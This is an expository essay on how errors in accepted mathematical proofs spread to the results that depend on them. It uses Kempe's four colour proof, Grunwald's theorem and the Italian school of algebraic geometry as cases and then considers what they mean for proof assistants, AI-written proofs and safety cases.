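# How errors in accepted proofs spread, and what that means for AI-written mathematics and safety arguments

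## Accepted proofs, gaps and dependent results

A mathematical proof derives a statement, the theorem, from statements that mathematicians already accept. Nearly all published proofs rely on theorems from earlier papers instead of starting from the axioms, and later proofs rely on the new theorems in turn. An error in a proof can therefore undermine results in papers far removed from the one that contains it. Stoimenow (2012) wrote in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* that if a flaw turns up in a theorem's proof and nobody has another proof, everything that rests on the theorem is potentially flawed.

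Mathematicians have long dealt with errors in accepted proofs, mostly successfully. These errors matter more now because AI systems write proofs that no person has read, and because engineers, including some AI developers, use mathematical arguments to support claims that a system is safe.

An accepted proof is one that experts in the field treat as settled and that others cite without rechecking. A dependent result is one whose proof uses an earlier result. Black-box use means citing a theorem for its statement without following its proof.

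### How a proof comes to be accepted

Journals usually send a submitted paper to just one referee because checking a proof takes so much work. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers. They estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one had once spent six weeks on a single paper. Referees mostly look for the place where the difficulty ought to be and read that closely, rather than reading line by line. One opened a 70-page paper straight at page 37. Steps that look plausible get less attention. Another referee found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and "simply believed the second part". The editors know this but still value refereeing because, as one put it, it "adds a bit of certainty". According to Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*,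 the aim is a literature that later authors can safely quote.

Mathematicians also learn a good deal through conversation. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, recalled that he learned what a proof was from seminars, papers and talk with other graduate students. He also noted that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the theorem, but Nick Katz found a gap in the proof while refereeing the paper. Brent (2021), in *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors*, recounts that Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor were close to giving up in September 1994 when Wiles saw how to get round the gap.

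Greiffenhagen's editors said that mistakes usually surface when someone tries to apply a result or prove it another way, and that confidence in a paper grows as people rely on it without trouble. But relying on a result doesn't always test it. A mathematician tests a theorem when she adapts its proof or uses it to derive something she can check separately. If she only cites the statement, she adds a dependent result without testing anything, so a paper with many citations may have been checked very little.

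Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, know mathematicians who reprove even classical results before building on them, and many others who use such results as black boxes. They observe that when mathematicians do the latter, a new theorem is only as reliable as the refereeing of the papers it cites, and of the papers those cite, and so on.

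Mathematicians who rely on a theorem without checking its proof may have reasons other than laziness. Stoimenow points out that applying a theorem often takes quite different knowledge from following its proof. Some proofs are also enormous. Frederick Almgren's work on the regularity of minimal surfaces ran to 1,728 pages in preprint, and Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales, who wanted to cite it, as saying he would be very fortunate to work through it in a year. There may also be few people able to check a proof. One of Greiffenhagen's editors guessed that only five people in the world could follow every detail of some papers. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard told a Cambridge seminar that to know which published results to believe, one has to belong to an in-crowd with access to the right experts.

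Many mathematicians guard against errors by waiting to rely on a proof until several experts say they have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) defends this practice on the grounds that experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each one who finds nothing wrong makes a substantial error less likely. That argument depends on the checks being different. A common-cause error, meaning a mistake or assumption that all the experts share, would defeat every check at once.

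### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether four are enough for every map. In 1879 the *American Journal of Mathematics* published a proof that they are, by Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley.

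Kempe's plan, described in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016), was to show that there is no smallest map that needs five colours. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. Kempe proved from Euler's formula (countries plus meeting points equals borders plus two) that every such map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If a smallest map needing five colours existed, removing that country would leave a smaller map that needs only four. Kempe would colour the smaller map, put the country back, and look for a colour to give it.

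A country with two or three neighbours always has at least one of the four colours left over. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, no colour is left, but Kempe correctly showed how to free one. His method uses the chain of alternately red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If this chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged and frees green.

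The trouble is with the pentagon, a country with five neighbours. Suppose the neighbours are coloured blue, red, yellow, green and red, in order. In the hard case, a blue–yellow chain joins the blue and yellow neighbours, and a blue–green chain joins the blue and green ones. The blue–yellow chain separates the red neighbour between blue and yellow from the green neighbour, so Kempe swapped red and green in the red–green chain containing that red neighbour. The blue–green chain separates the other red neighbour from the yellow one, so he swapped red and yellow in the red–yellow chain containing that other red neighbour. He concluded that no neighbour was now red, so the pentagon could be coloured red.

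Either swap works on its own, but both chains run through blue countries, so they can cross. One swap may then turn a green country red while the other turns the yellow country next to it red.

For eleven years, nobody noticed the error in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. William Story had read the paper before publication and simplified it, and Kempe won great acclaim and published two improved versions. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, produced a map on which Kempe's procedure fails. According to Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, the map exposed a subtlety that every other mathematician had missed. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* quotes Heawood's description of "a defect in the now apparently recognised proof" and reports that Kempe himself told the London Mathematical Society about the error and said he could not correct it. In 1896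 Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the same error, apparently without having heard of Heawood.

Kempe's proof probably lasted partly because the theorem is true. Anyone who tested its conclusion on actual maps would have found that four colours were enough. A test could expose the error only by applying Kempe's method to a map where the chains tangle, and de la Vallée Poussin's example of such a map has fifteen countries.

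A repair is a new argument that restores a result, or a weaker form of it, after someone finds an error. In the same paper, Heawood repaired the result in a weaker form by proving that five colours always suffice. The full theorem was not proved until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the pentagon with a list of 1,834 configurations and had a computer check each one, using Kempe's colour swaps as a basic tool. Their proof also had minor errors, which Brent notes they corrected in a 1989 book. Later proofs are shorter or more secure. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which software checks every step.

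### Gaps, false theorems and misquotations

Kempe's proof had a gap, meaning a step that is missing or does not follow, whether or not the theorem is true. Referees usually deal with gaps. Greiffenhagen's editors seldom saw a referee find a fatal mistake in a paper, but referees constantly reported steps that they could not follow. Often they could not tell whether the author had left out something routine or had no argument for the step.

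A false theorem is an accepted statement that is itself untrue, so no repair of its proof is possible. Brent found a small one in 2021, when Léo Agélas sent him a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The argument extended an identity that Mladen Vassilev-Missana had published in a refereed journal in 2016, relating the Riemann zeta function $\zeta(s)$ to the sum $P(s)=\sum_p p^{-s}$ over the primes:

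$$\frac{2}{\zeta(s)} = 2 - 2P(s) + P(s)^2 - P(2s).$$

At $s=2$ the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230. A few lines of computer code were enough to refute the claim, which invalidated Agélas's proof. His theorem still turned out to be true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis by a different route. So a dependent result can lose its whole support and still be true, but nobody is entitled to rely on it until someone finds another proof.

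People can also misquote a correct theorem. The four colour theorem applies to maps in which every country is in one piece. Angola is in two pieces, because Cabinda is separated from the rest of the country. If both pieces must have the same colour, a country like this can border four others that all border one another, and the map then needs five colours. Citing the theorem for political maps is therefore an error, but rechecking the proof would never expose it, because the proof is sound. Finding the error requires comparing the theorem's conditions with how it is being used, and black-box use makes that comparison easy to skip.

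### Which results fall when one fails

We can picture mathematics as a graph in which each point is a result, with arrows to the results its proof uses. Kempe's theorem and four related results are a small real example. The result in the fourth row is by the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, who showed in 1880 that a statement about colouring borders is equivalent to the four colour theorem.

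| Result | Points to | After Heawood's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Counting lemma: some country has at most five neighbours | Euler's formula, outside this graph | Stands |
| Swap lemma: among four differently coloured neighbours, one swap frees a colour | Nothing in this graph | Stands |
| Four colour theorem | Counting lemma, swap lemma | Fails at the pentagon |
| Border theorem: three colours suffice for the borders, with three different ones at each meeting point | Four colour theorem | Loses this support |
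| Five colours suffice for every map | Four colour theorem | Survives with a new proof |

When the four colour theorem fails, every result with a path of arrows leading to it is suspect. Here, those results are the border theorem and the five colour statement. The two lemmas are safe because no path of arrows leads from them to the theorem.

The border theorem is equivalent to the four colour theorem, so no weaker result is enough to prove it. Tait thought he had a separate proof, which would have supported both theorems independently. Brent counts Tait's proof, along with Kempe's, among the false proofs that lasted eleven years.

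The five colour statement still holds. In 1880 it was trivial, because if four colours suffice, so do five. Without the four colour theorem, it still follows from the two lemmas. We can remove a country with at most five neighbours, colour the rest of the map with five colours, and put the country back. The only difficult case is when it has five neighbours in five different colours. Applying the swap lemma to any four of them frees one of their colours without changing the fifth neighbour. This takes only one swap, so the problem of two swaps interfering with each other doesn't arise. Heawood could save the result because its proof uses only part of what Kempe claimed.

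He could not have learned this from the arrows alone. An arrow shows that one proof cites another result, but not how much of that result the proof needs. To find out what still holds when a result fails, somebody has to read each dependent proof.

### Proof assistants, safety cases and rare disasters

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted, so a reader can rely on the kernel without trusting the person or program that wrote the proof. The kernel is not reliable if the checker has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. The formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, may also differ from the theorem people had in mind, and the kernel cannot detect the difference.

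Alpöge's proof shows how far black-box use can now go. He released it on 20 November 2026 as seventeen million lines of Lean, with a four-page note that does not contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof. Nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers. Lean also exposed a gap in a proof by Fukui, a psychiatrist. When he was putting his own argument about magic squares into Lean, the last step forced him to state a claim that his manuscript had passed over without proof.

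A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Like the graph, it has a top claim that rests on lower ones, though some of these are measurements or expert judgements rather than theorems. Partial repair is less likely to be enough for a safety case. When a proof that four colours suffice for any map failed, mathematicians still valued a proof that five do, but a weaker guarantee may be of no use to someone deciding whether an aircraft can fly.

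In his essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* (2012), the independent writer Gwern Branwen raised the general problem of how much confidence an argument about a rare disaster can justify if some proofs are wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one in a thousand such arguments contains a fatal error (both numbers are invented). The argument's chance of being wrong is then a million times higher than the chance of catastrophe it gives. The real risk therefore depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is wrong, which the argument itself cannot establish.

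Gwern divides errors into those where the proof is wrong but the theorem is true, and those where the theorem is also false. The difference matters a lot to anyone relying on the conclusion. Kempe's error did mapmakers no harm because the four-colour theorem is true, but a false theorem about a machine's safety could get people killed. Mumford (1994), an e-mail from the algebraic geometer David Mumford's Harvard address, makes much the same distinction between true theorems with faulty proofs that mathematicians eventually repaired, such as Dehn's lemma in topology, and big, widely publicised theorems that were simply incorrect. It adds that one would almost have to be a historian to find out whether later results had seriously depended on the incorrect theorems.

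## Grunwald's theorem: a false statement proved twice

Kempe's theorem was true, so mathematicians could later prove it correctly. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald, a student of the German number theorist Helmut Hasse, published a false theorem, and in 1942 George Whaples gave a second flawed proof of it. Number theorists relied on the result until 1948, when Shianghao Wang, a graduate student at Princeton, found a counterexample that takes a few lines of algebra to check.

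### From local powers to global ones

Number theorists often test whether an equation has a solution in the rational numbers by first looking for solutions in larger number systems, where the question is easier. These systems are the real numbers and, for each prime $p$, the $p$-adic numbers. The $p$-adic numbers fill the gaps between the rationals as the real numbers do, except that two numbers count as close when a high power of $p$ divides their difference. A whole number is an $n$th power in the $p$-adic numbers exactly when it leaves the same remainder as some $n$th power on division by $p$, by $p^2$, by $p^3$ and so on.

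An $n$th power in the rationals is also an $n$th power in all these larger systems. Grunwald claimed a converse, that a rational number is an $n$th power in the rationals if it is an $n$th power in the $p$-adic numbers for all but finitely many primes $p$. He claimed the same for every number field. A number field is a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the rationals, such as the numbers $a+b\sqrt7$ with $a$ and $b$ rational. The claim is true for squares.

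Grunwald's main theorem was about cyclic extensions. A cyclic extension of degree $n$ is a larger field with $n$ symmetries over the smaller one, all of them repetitions of a single symmetry. According to the theorem, as Roquette (2004) states it in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem in historical perspective*, if we choose a cyclic extension of the local number system at each of finitely many primes of a number field, then some cyclic extension of the number field matches every choice, and its degree can be any common multiple of the local degrees. In *The Grunwald-Wang Theorem*, Luedtke (2013) notes that mathematicians often use one name for both this theorem and the one about powers, and derives the correct version of the first from the correct version of the second.

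### Why 16 is a counterexample

Take $n=8$ and the number 16. The polynomial whose roots are the eighth roots of 16 splits into four quadratics:

$$x^8-16=(x^4-4)(x^4+4)=(x^2-2)(x^2+2)(x^2-2x+2)(x^2+2x+2).$$

The last two factors are $(x-1)^2+1$ and $(x+1)^2+1$, so they have roots wherever $-1$ is a square. The first factor has a root wherever 2 is a square, and the second wherever $-2$ is. None of 2, $-2$ and $-1$ is a square in the rationals, so 16 is not an eighth power there. In the real numbers 2 is a square, and $(\sqrt2)^8=16$.

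Now let $p$ be an odd prime. Half of the nonzero remainders modulo $p$ are squares. Multiplying by a fixed non-square turns every square into a non-square, so it must turn every non-square into a square. The product of two non-squares is therefore a square. If neither $-1$ nor 2 is a square modulo $p$, their product $-2$ is. So at least one of $-1$, 2 and $-2$ is a square, and $x^8-16$ has a root modulo $p$. At $x=3$, for example, the four factors are 7, 11, 5 and 17, so 3 is a root modulo each of those primes, with a different factor equal to zero each time.

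A square root modulo $p$ extends to a $p$-adic square root. Let $c$ be one of $-1$, 2 and $-2$ that is a square modulo $p$, and suppose $p^k$ divides $r^2-c$. Replacing $r$ by $r+tp^k$ changes $r^2$ by $2rtp^k$ plus a multiple of $p^{k+1}$. Since $p$ divides neither 2 nor $r$, we can choose $t$ so that $p^{k+1}$ divides the new difference. Repeating this gives a square root of $c$ in the $p$-adic numbers, and with it an eighth root of 16.

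That leaves $p=2$. In the 2-adic numbers, 16 is not an eighth power, because $16=2^4$ and the exponent of 2 in any eighth power is a multiple of 8. But Grunwald allowed finitely many exceptions, so 16 is still a counterexample to his theorem. In the field of numbers $a+b\sqrt7$ there are no exceptions. Since $-7$ is a square in the 2-adic numbers, adding $\sqrt7$ to them also adds $\sqrt{-1}$, which makes 16 an eighth power there too. It is still not an eighth power in the field itself, because the field contains no square root of $-1$, 2 or $-2$.

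The same number disproves the theorem about extensions. The 2-adic numbers have a cyclic extension of degree 8 in which 2 remains prime. If Grunwald were right, the rationals would have a cyclic extension $L$, also of degree 8, that matches it at 2. The norm of an element is the product of its images under all the symmetries of the extension. In the 2-adic extension, every nonzero norm contains 2 to a power that is a multiple of 8, so 16 is not a norm. In the real numbers and at every odd prime, 16 is an eighth power, so it is a norm from $L$ there. Class field theory is the theory of extensions whose symmetries commute. One of its laws is that a rational number cannot be a norm everywhere except at one prime, so $L$ does not exist.

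### The step that failed

Roquette traces the error to a lemma in Grunwald's 1932 doctoral thesis, which the 1933 paper cited. The lemma concerned a prime $p$, and Grunwald did not see that $p=2$ needed separate treatment.

Whaples went wrong by writing $a^{1/n}$ for a root of $x^n-a$ as though it didn't matter which root he meant. If one irreducible factor of $x^n-a$ has a root at nearly every prime, that factor must have degree one, and $a$ is an $n$th power. But the hypothesis implies only that at each prime some factor has a root, and that factor can change from prime to prime, as it does when $a=16$.

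The slip is harmless for most $n$. It is enough to consider $n$ a power of a single prime. Adding the $n$th roots of unity (the numbers whose $n$th power is 1) to the number field gives an extension that contains the roots of all the factors. Suppose this extension is cyclic and its degree is a power of the same prime. Then the fields from the number field up to the extension form a chain, each inside the next. A root of any factor generates a field in this chain, so the smallest of the generated fields lies inside all the others. The factor whose root generates the smallest field therefore has a root at nearly every prime, which is what the proof needs. For powers of odd primes the extension is always cyclic, and a short extra argument deals with its degree.

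The chain breaks at 8. *The theorem of Grunwald-Wang in the setting of valuation theory* points out that adding the eighth roots of unity to the rationals gives a field of degree 4 that is not cyclic. This field contains three quadratic fields, generated by $\sqrt{-1}$, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{-2}$, and none of the three contains another. The example of 16 uses the same square roots, with different ones for different primes.

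The corrected result, the Grunwald–Wang theorem, adds one condition. Let $2^t$ be the highest power of 2 that divides $n$. If adding the $2^t$-th roots of unity to the number field gives a cyclic extension, both of Grunwald's claims hold as stated. The condition is always met when 8 does not divide $n$ or when the field contains $\sqrt{-1}$ or $\sqrt{-2}$.

Even where the condition fails, the exceptions are limited. Over the rationals, the only numbers that are eighth powers at nearly every prime are the true eighth powers and 16 times those. A cyclic extension with the chosen local behaviour also still exists if we allow a larger degree. For instance, the 17th roots of unity generate a cyclic extension of the rationals of degree 16 that matches the local extension in Wang's example at the prime 2, although no cyclic extension of degree 8 does.

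### What rested on the theorem

The most important result that depended on Grunwald's theorem was older than his paper. A division algebra is a number system in which we can divide by anything except zero but the order of multiplication may matter, as with Hamilton's quaternions. Its centre is the set of elements that commute with everything. In a paper that reached the journal in November 1931, Richard Brauer, Hasse and Emmy Noether proved that every division algebra whose centre is a number field is cyclic. This means we can build it from a cyclic extension $L$ of the number field, of degree $n$, and one more element $u$, where $u^n$ lies in the number field and moving $u$ past an element of $L$ applies the basic symmetry to that element. Emil Artin, a leading figure in class field theory, called the proof "the greatest advance in number theory of the last years".

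The published proof needed a cyclic extension of degree $n$ whose local degrees at finitely many primes were multiples of given numbers, but it did not prove that one exists. For that, it cited a footnote in another of Hasse's papers, where he wrote only that the proof would appear elsewhere. According to Roquette, Howard Engstrom, an American visitor to Göttingen, planned to write up a proof from Hasse's outline but went home to Yale without finishing it. Roquette could find no sign that Engstrom ever published one. Hasse then saw that the methods in Grunwald's thesis would give a proof, and suggested that Grunwald publish it separately. Grunwald seemed to prove far more than Hasse had asked for.

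The theorem on division algebras survived because Hasse needed only the right local degrees, while Grunwald had claimed that the local extensions could be matched exactly. In Wang's example, 2 does not remain prime in any cyclic extension of the rationals of degree 8. But $\cos(\pi/16)$ generates a cyclic extension of degree 8 whose local degree at 2 is also 8. There 2 becomes the eighth power of a prime, which makes no difference to Hasse's argument. In 1950 Hasse proved the weaker statement in every case, including those where Grunwald's fails.

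Other results that relied on Grunwald's theorem could be proved from even less. In 1933 Hasse had already published a fairly elementary proof of an existence theorem that does not specify the degree of the extension. It shows that every division algebra becomes cyclic after we pass to matrices over it, which is enough for many applications, including Hasse's proof of Artin's reciprocity law, the central theorem of class field theory. He had also used Grunwald's theorem to show that the exponent and the index, two measures of an algebra's complexity, are equal over number fields. In a February 1935 letter to the American algebraist Adrian Albert, he observed that this proof works with any suitable extension, cyclic or not, and that such extensions are easy to construct.

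The same letter gave a proof for division algebras of prime degree that used a new theorem of Albert's instead of Grunwald's. Hasse hoped to do the same for prime powers, which would have covered every case, but in 1938 Albert found a counterexample to the generalisation Hasse wanted. Hasse was looking for simpler arguments, not for an error, because he thought the proof too heavy for so basic a result. By the time Wang found a counterexample to Grunwald's theorem, Hasse's search had already shown that several results that relied on the theorem could be proved without it.

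### Why the second proof gave no protection

A second proof is a check only if its author would probably get stuck if the statement were false. Everyone believed Grunwald's theorem, and Whaples set out to simplify its proof by removing the analytic methods that Grunwald had needed. But the error was elsewhere in the proof. Both men used class field theory and missed the exceptional behaviour of powers of 2, so this was a common-cause error.

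Readers missed the error too. Claude Chevalley, who had helped to build class field theory, reviewed Whaples's paper and warned of misprints in the proof of its fundamental lemma, but did not say that the main result was false. In the spring of 1948 Artin ran a seminar on class field theory at Princeton, where a student, Bill Mills, presented Whaples's proof. John Tate, who was in the audience and later became a leading number theorist, described what followed in a letter to Roquette. Some days after the talk, Wang came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof, and an hour or two later he had a counterexample to the theorem itself. Tate recalled the astonishment that "a famous theorem with two published proofs" could be wrong when everyone in the seminar had heard one of those proofs and noticed nothing.

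Ernst Trost had published the essential calculation in 1934. He proved by elementary means that when 8 divides $n$, a whole number can be an $n$th power modulo nearly every prime without being an $n$th power, because it may instead be $2^{n/2}$ times an $n$th power. For $n=8$ that factor is 16. Apparently nobody, including Trost, connected this with Grunwald's theorem. Trying small cases at random would not have helped much either, since there are no counterexamples below $n=8$, and for $n=8$ the only ones are 16 times an eighth power.

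Number theorists also had reason to be wary of the prime 2. According to Conrad's *History of Class Field Theory*, Leopold Kronecker announced in 1853 that every extension of the rationals with commuting symmetries lies in a field generated by roots of unity. He admitted that his proof had difficulties when the degree was a power of 2. Heinrich Weber's 1886 proof, the first that mathematicians accepted, also had an error at 2, which went unnoticed for about ninety years. That theorem was true, and David Hilbert proved it correctly by his own method in 1896, so it had a correct proof for most of those years.

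The corrected Grunwald theorem has better support than the original. Wang proved it in his doctoral thesis, and Hasse, who knew the counterexample but not the thesis, published his own correction in 1950. Both used class field theory, and Hasse asked whether the theorem could be proved without it. Lorenz and Roquette later did so using Kummer theory, a more elementary account of extensions made by adding $n$th roots. They state the condition on roots of unity as a hypothesis from the start.

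## The Italian school of algebraic geometry: errors across a whole field

After Wang refuted a single theorem, number theorists soon knew what they could keep, but by the 1940s mathematicians outside the Italian school of algebraic geometry could no longer tell which of its theorems were true. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, date the school from 1860, when Luigi Cremona took up a chair at Bologna, to Francesco Severi's death in 1961. Its other leading members were Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques.

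Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations define. The Italian school's great achievement was to classify algebraic surfaces. The coordinates of these surfaces are complex numbers, each with two real components, so a surface has four real dimensions and nobody can picture it directly. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) recounts Castelnuovo's 1928 explanation of how he and Enriques had worked. The two men built many examples and sorted them into two imaginary display cases, one for surfaces that behaved much like plane curves and one for the exceptions. When they guessed a property that both kinds seemed to share, they tested it on new examples and looked for a proof only if it passed.

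Castelnuovo told his readers when he was guessing. In 1889 he solved a counting problem by letting a complicated curve break up into simpler ones, and he admitted that he had no real proof that the number of solutions stays the same when the curve breaks up. Felix Klein proved this with topology in 1892, and Severi gave an algebraic argument in 1921.

### The completeness theorem and its failed proofs

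A curve on a surface can often move, as a straight line on a cylinder can slide around it. Changing the coefficients of an equation produces some of these movements, but on irregular surfaces curves can also move in other ways. According to what the Italians called the fundamental theorem, the number of independent extra ways is $q=p_g-p_a$, where the geometric genus $p_g$ and the arithmetic genus $p_a$ are whole numbers that measure the complexity of the surface.

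The Italians tried to prove this through a statement about points. As one curve in a moving family approaches another, $C$, the points where the two meet approach a limiting set of points on $C$. Roth's 1963 obituary, *Francesco Severi*, describes how Severi surprised Enriques in 1904 with the idea of studying these limiting sets, which he called the characteristic series. Enriques soon published a proof that the series is complete. In effect, he claimed that every way $C$ can begin to move comes from a family in which it does move.

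Enriques correctly showed that enough first steps are possible, but he wrongly assumed that a curve that can begin to move can always continue. The parabola $y=x^2$ and the line $y=0$ show how this assumption can fail. If a point starts where they touch and moves a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along the line, it is $\varepsilon^2$ below the parabola. To first order the point stays on both curves, but it cannot actually move while staying on both, because they meet nowhere else.

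| Year | Author | What became of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | Relied on an unproved assumption about infinitely close curves |
| 1905 | Severi | Relied on the same assumption |
| 1910 | Henri Poincaré | Correct, but used analysis |
| 1936, 1942 | Enriques | Right idea, with gaps |
| 1938 | Beniamino Segre | Beyond repair |
| 1942 | Severi | Contained a radical error |
| 1966 | David Mumford | Correct and purely algebraic |

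Geometers generally accepted the first two proofs until 1921, when Severi himself found the flaw. By then they had used the theorem widely. Roth considered it indispensable to the theory of integrals on surfaces that the Italians developed from 1905, and thought it fortunate that nobody had questioned the theorem sooner. The results that relied on it survived because Poincaré's proof supported them from 1910. But the claim about completeness was too broad. Guido Zappa later found families of curves for which it fails, although it holds for the large families that the fundamental theorem needs.

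Enriques and Severi did not think analysis a satisfactory way to settle a question in algebra, so they kept looking for another proof. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, translated Enriques's 1936 attempt and worked out how to complete it. Enriques wanted to keep the curve moving by adding its first tiny step to itself again and again. Take two steps $t_1$ and $t_2$, so small that $t_1^2=t_2^2=0$. Their sum $s=t_1+t_2$ satisfies

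$$s^2=2t_1t_2,$$

which is not zero, so two first-order steps make a second-order one. To describe the result using $s$ alone, we have to replace $t_1t_2$ by $s^2/2$. With $n$ steps, we have to divide by $n!$.

We can do this with complex numbers but not in characteristic $p$, where adding $p$ copies of 1 gives 0. The fundamental theorem is false in characteristic $p$, so any proof that would also work there must contain an error. Enriques's idea passes this test, though he knew nothing of the algebra behind it.

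The same paper also contains an argument from general position, which means assuming that a typical choice avoids the bad cases. Enriques traced out his new curves by sweeping a one-parameter family of other curves across the surface. The construction can fail if a certain set of points on one of those curves is exceptional. Enriques later replied that exceptional sets are rare, but he didn't explain why a typical family would avoid them, and Mumford could not tell whether it does.

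In 1942 Enriques and Severi published rival proofs in the same Swiss journal. Three years later Enriques wrote to Segre, a former student of Severi's, that his own proof had been wrong and that understanding why had shown him the error in Severi's. Severi had also soon found the mistake in his own proof, while lecturing on it.

### Severi's finiteness assumption

A more damaging error concerned sets of points. A zero-cycle is a finite list of points, each with an integer multiplicity, possibly negative. Two sets of $n$ points are rationally equivalent if, perhaps after we add the same extra points to both, one can turn into the other through a family parametrized by a projective line (the complex numbers plus a point at infinity).

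On a curve, the equivalence classes form a space whose dimension is the genus of the curve. Severi thought it almost evident that the classes on a surface also form a finite-dimensional space. In a 1934 paper he assumed without proof that finitely many numerical conditions guarantee that a class contains a cycle with no negative multiplicities.

In *Rational equivalence of 0-cycles on surfaces* (1969), submitted in November 1968, Mumford proved that this is false for every surface with $p_g>0$. Such a surface carries a holomorphic 2-form, which assigns a kind of signed area to each pair of directions at a point. If $n$ points move at once, we can add up their $n$ areas.

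Mumford considered a family of sets of $n$ points that are all equivalent to one another. He joined each set to one fixed set by a projective line, adding extra points where necessary. The total area cannot vary along such a line, and the extra points contribute the same amount at both ends. At the fixed end the original points don't move, so their area is zero there and therefore on the whole family.

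This limits the size of the family. A set of $n$ points on a surface has $2n$ parameters, two for each point. For typical sets, the total area can vanish only on families of dimension at most $n$, just as area in a plane vanishes along a line but not on the plane itself. So it takes at least $n$ parameters to tell the classes apart, and $n$ can be as large as we like.

Mumford credited the method to Severi, who had studied how 2-forms restrict equivalent cycles but had not seen that these restrictions contradicted his own assumption. Mumford wrote that in this case the Italians' technique was "superior to their vaunted intuition".

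*On the Infinitesimal Theory of Chow Groups* (2014) reports that the assumption led Severi to several false conclusions. Severi didn't always state where he used the assumption, so Mumford often found it hard to tell which results depended on it. Where Severi hadn't stated it, nobody could find the dependent results without reworking the papers.

Severi may still be right about surfaces with $p_g=0$. Spencer Bloch conjectured that the classes on these surfaces are finite-dimensional, and *The Bloch conjecture* (2025) lists several types of surface for which geometers have proved it. *Bloch's conjecture on surfaces with $p_g=q=0, K^2=9$* (2025) adds another and mentions a preprint in which Vladimir Guletskii claims to prove the general case.

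### The 52-node bound

A node is a point where a surface looks like the tip of a double cone. A surface of degree 4 in three-dimensional space has at most 16 nodes, and one of degree 5 has at most 31. In 1946 Severi published what he took to be a proof that a sextic, a surface of degree 6, has at most 52. Wolf Barth's sextic, published in 1996, has 65. With $\varphi=(1+\sqrt5)/2$, the golden ratio, its equation is

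$$4(\varphi^2x^2-y^2)(\varphi^2y^2-z^2)(\varphi^2z^2-x^2)=(1+2\varphi)(x^2+y^2+z^2-1)^2.$$

We can count the nodes from the equation. The left side is a product of six linear factors, so it vanishes on six planes through the origin. The bracket on the right vanishes on a sphere. Wherever two of the planes cross on the sphere, both sides vanish to second order and the surface has a node. Each of the 15 pairs of planes crosses in a line that meets the sphere twice, which gives 30 nodes. Each pair also gives one node at infinity, for 15 more. The constant $1+2\varphi$ produces the last 20, including the point $(1,1,1)$, where both sides equal $4\varphi^3$.

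In 1997 David Jaffe and Daniel Ruberman proved that no sextic has more than 65 nodes. Little else seems to have relied on Severi's bound, so this error did less harm than his false finiteness assumption.

### Why the errors lasted

When Heawood published the gap in Kempe's proof, nobody disputed it. The Italians' arguments often lacked the precise definitions that a critic needs to show so clearly that a step fails. Enriques avoided equations and never defined his infinitely close curves precisely. Mumford had trouble finding a precise definition of rational equivalence in Severi's work, and mathematicians were still discussing the matter at their 1954 international congress.

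Enriques didn't always feel the need for a proof. He and Fabio Conforto, a former student who worked closely with him, had tried in vain to prove a certain statement, and on a walk Conforto told him that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and replied that Conforto might as well say he couldn't see the dog. They included the statement in their book on rational surfaces, and in 1947 Conforto thought it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

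Severi's authority made errors harder to correct. He was the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia, and in 1939 he founded a national institute for advanced mathematics, which he headed for life. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that this position let him impose inadequately proved results on the community. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo's *Francesco Severi* (2018) includes a letter in which Severi called parts of a draft by Segre mediocre, complained that it ranked him too low, and told Segre that he didn't understand algebraic geometry deeply enough to judge.

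Roth wrote that almost every algebraic geometer of the previous two generations had learned the subject from Severi's papers. The people best placed to check Severi's work were therefore likely to share his assumptions, and an error in those assumptions could easily get past them all.

Authority does not explain why geometers accepted the earliest errors, however. In 1904 Severi was in his mid-twenties and junior to Enriques, yet geometers accepted the flawed proofs for about seventeen years, and Severi himself exposed the flaws. The theorem's main conclusion was true, as Kempe's was, which is probably why geometers did not suspect the proofs.

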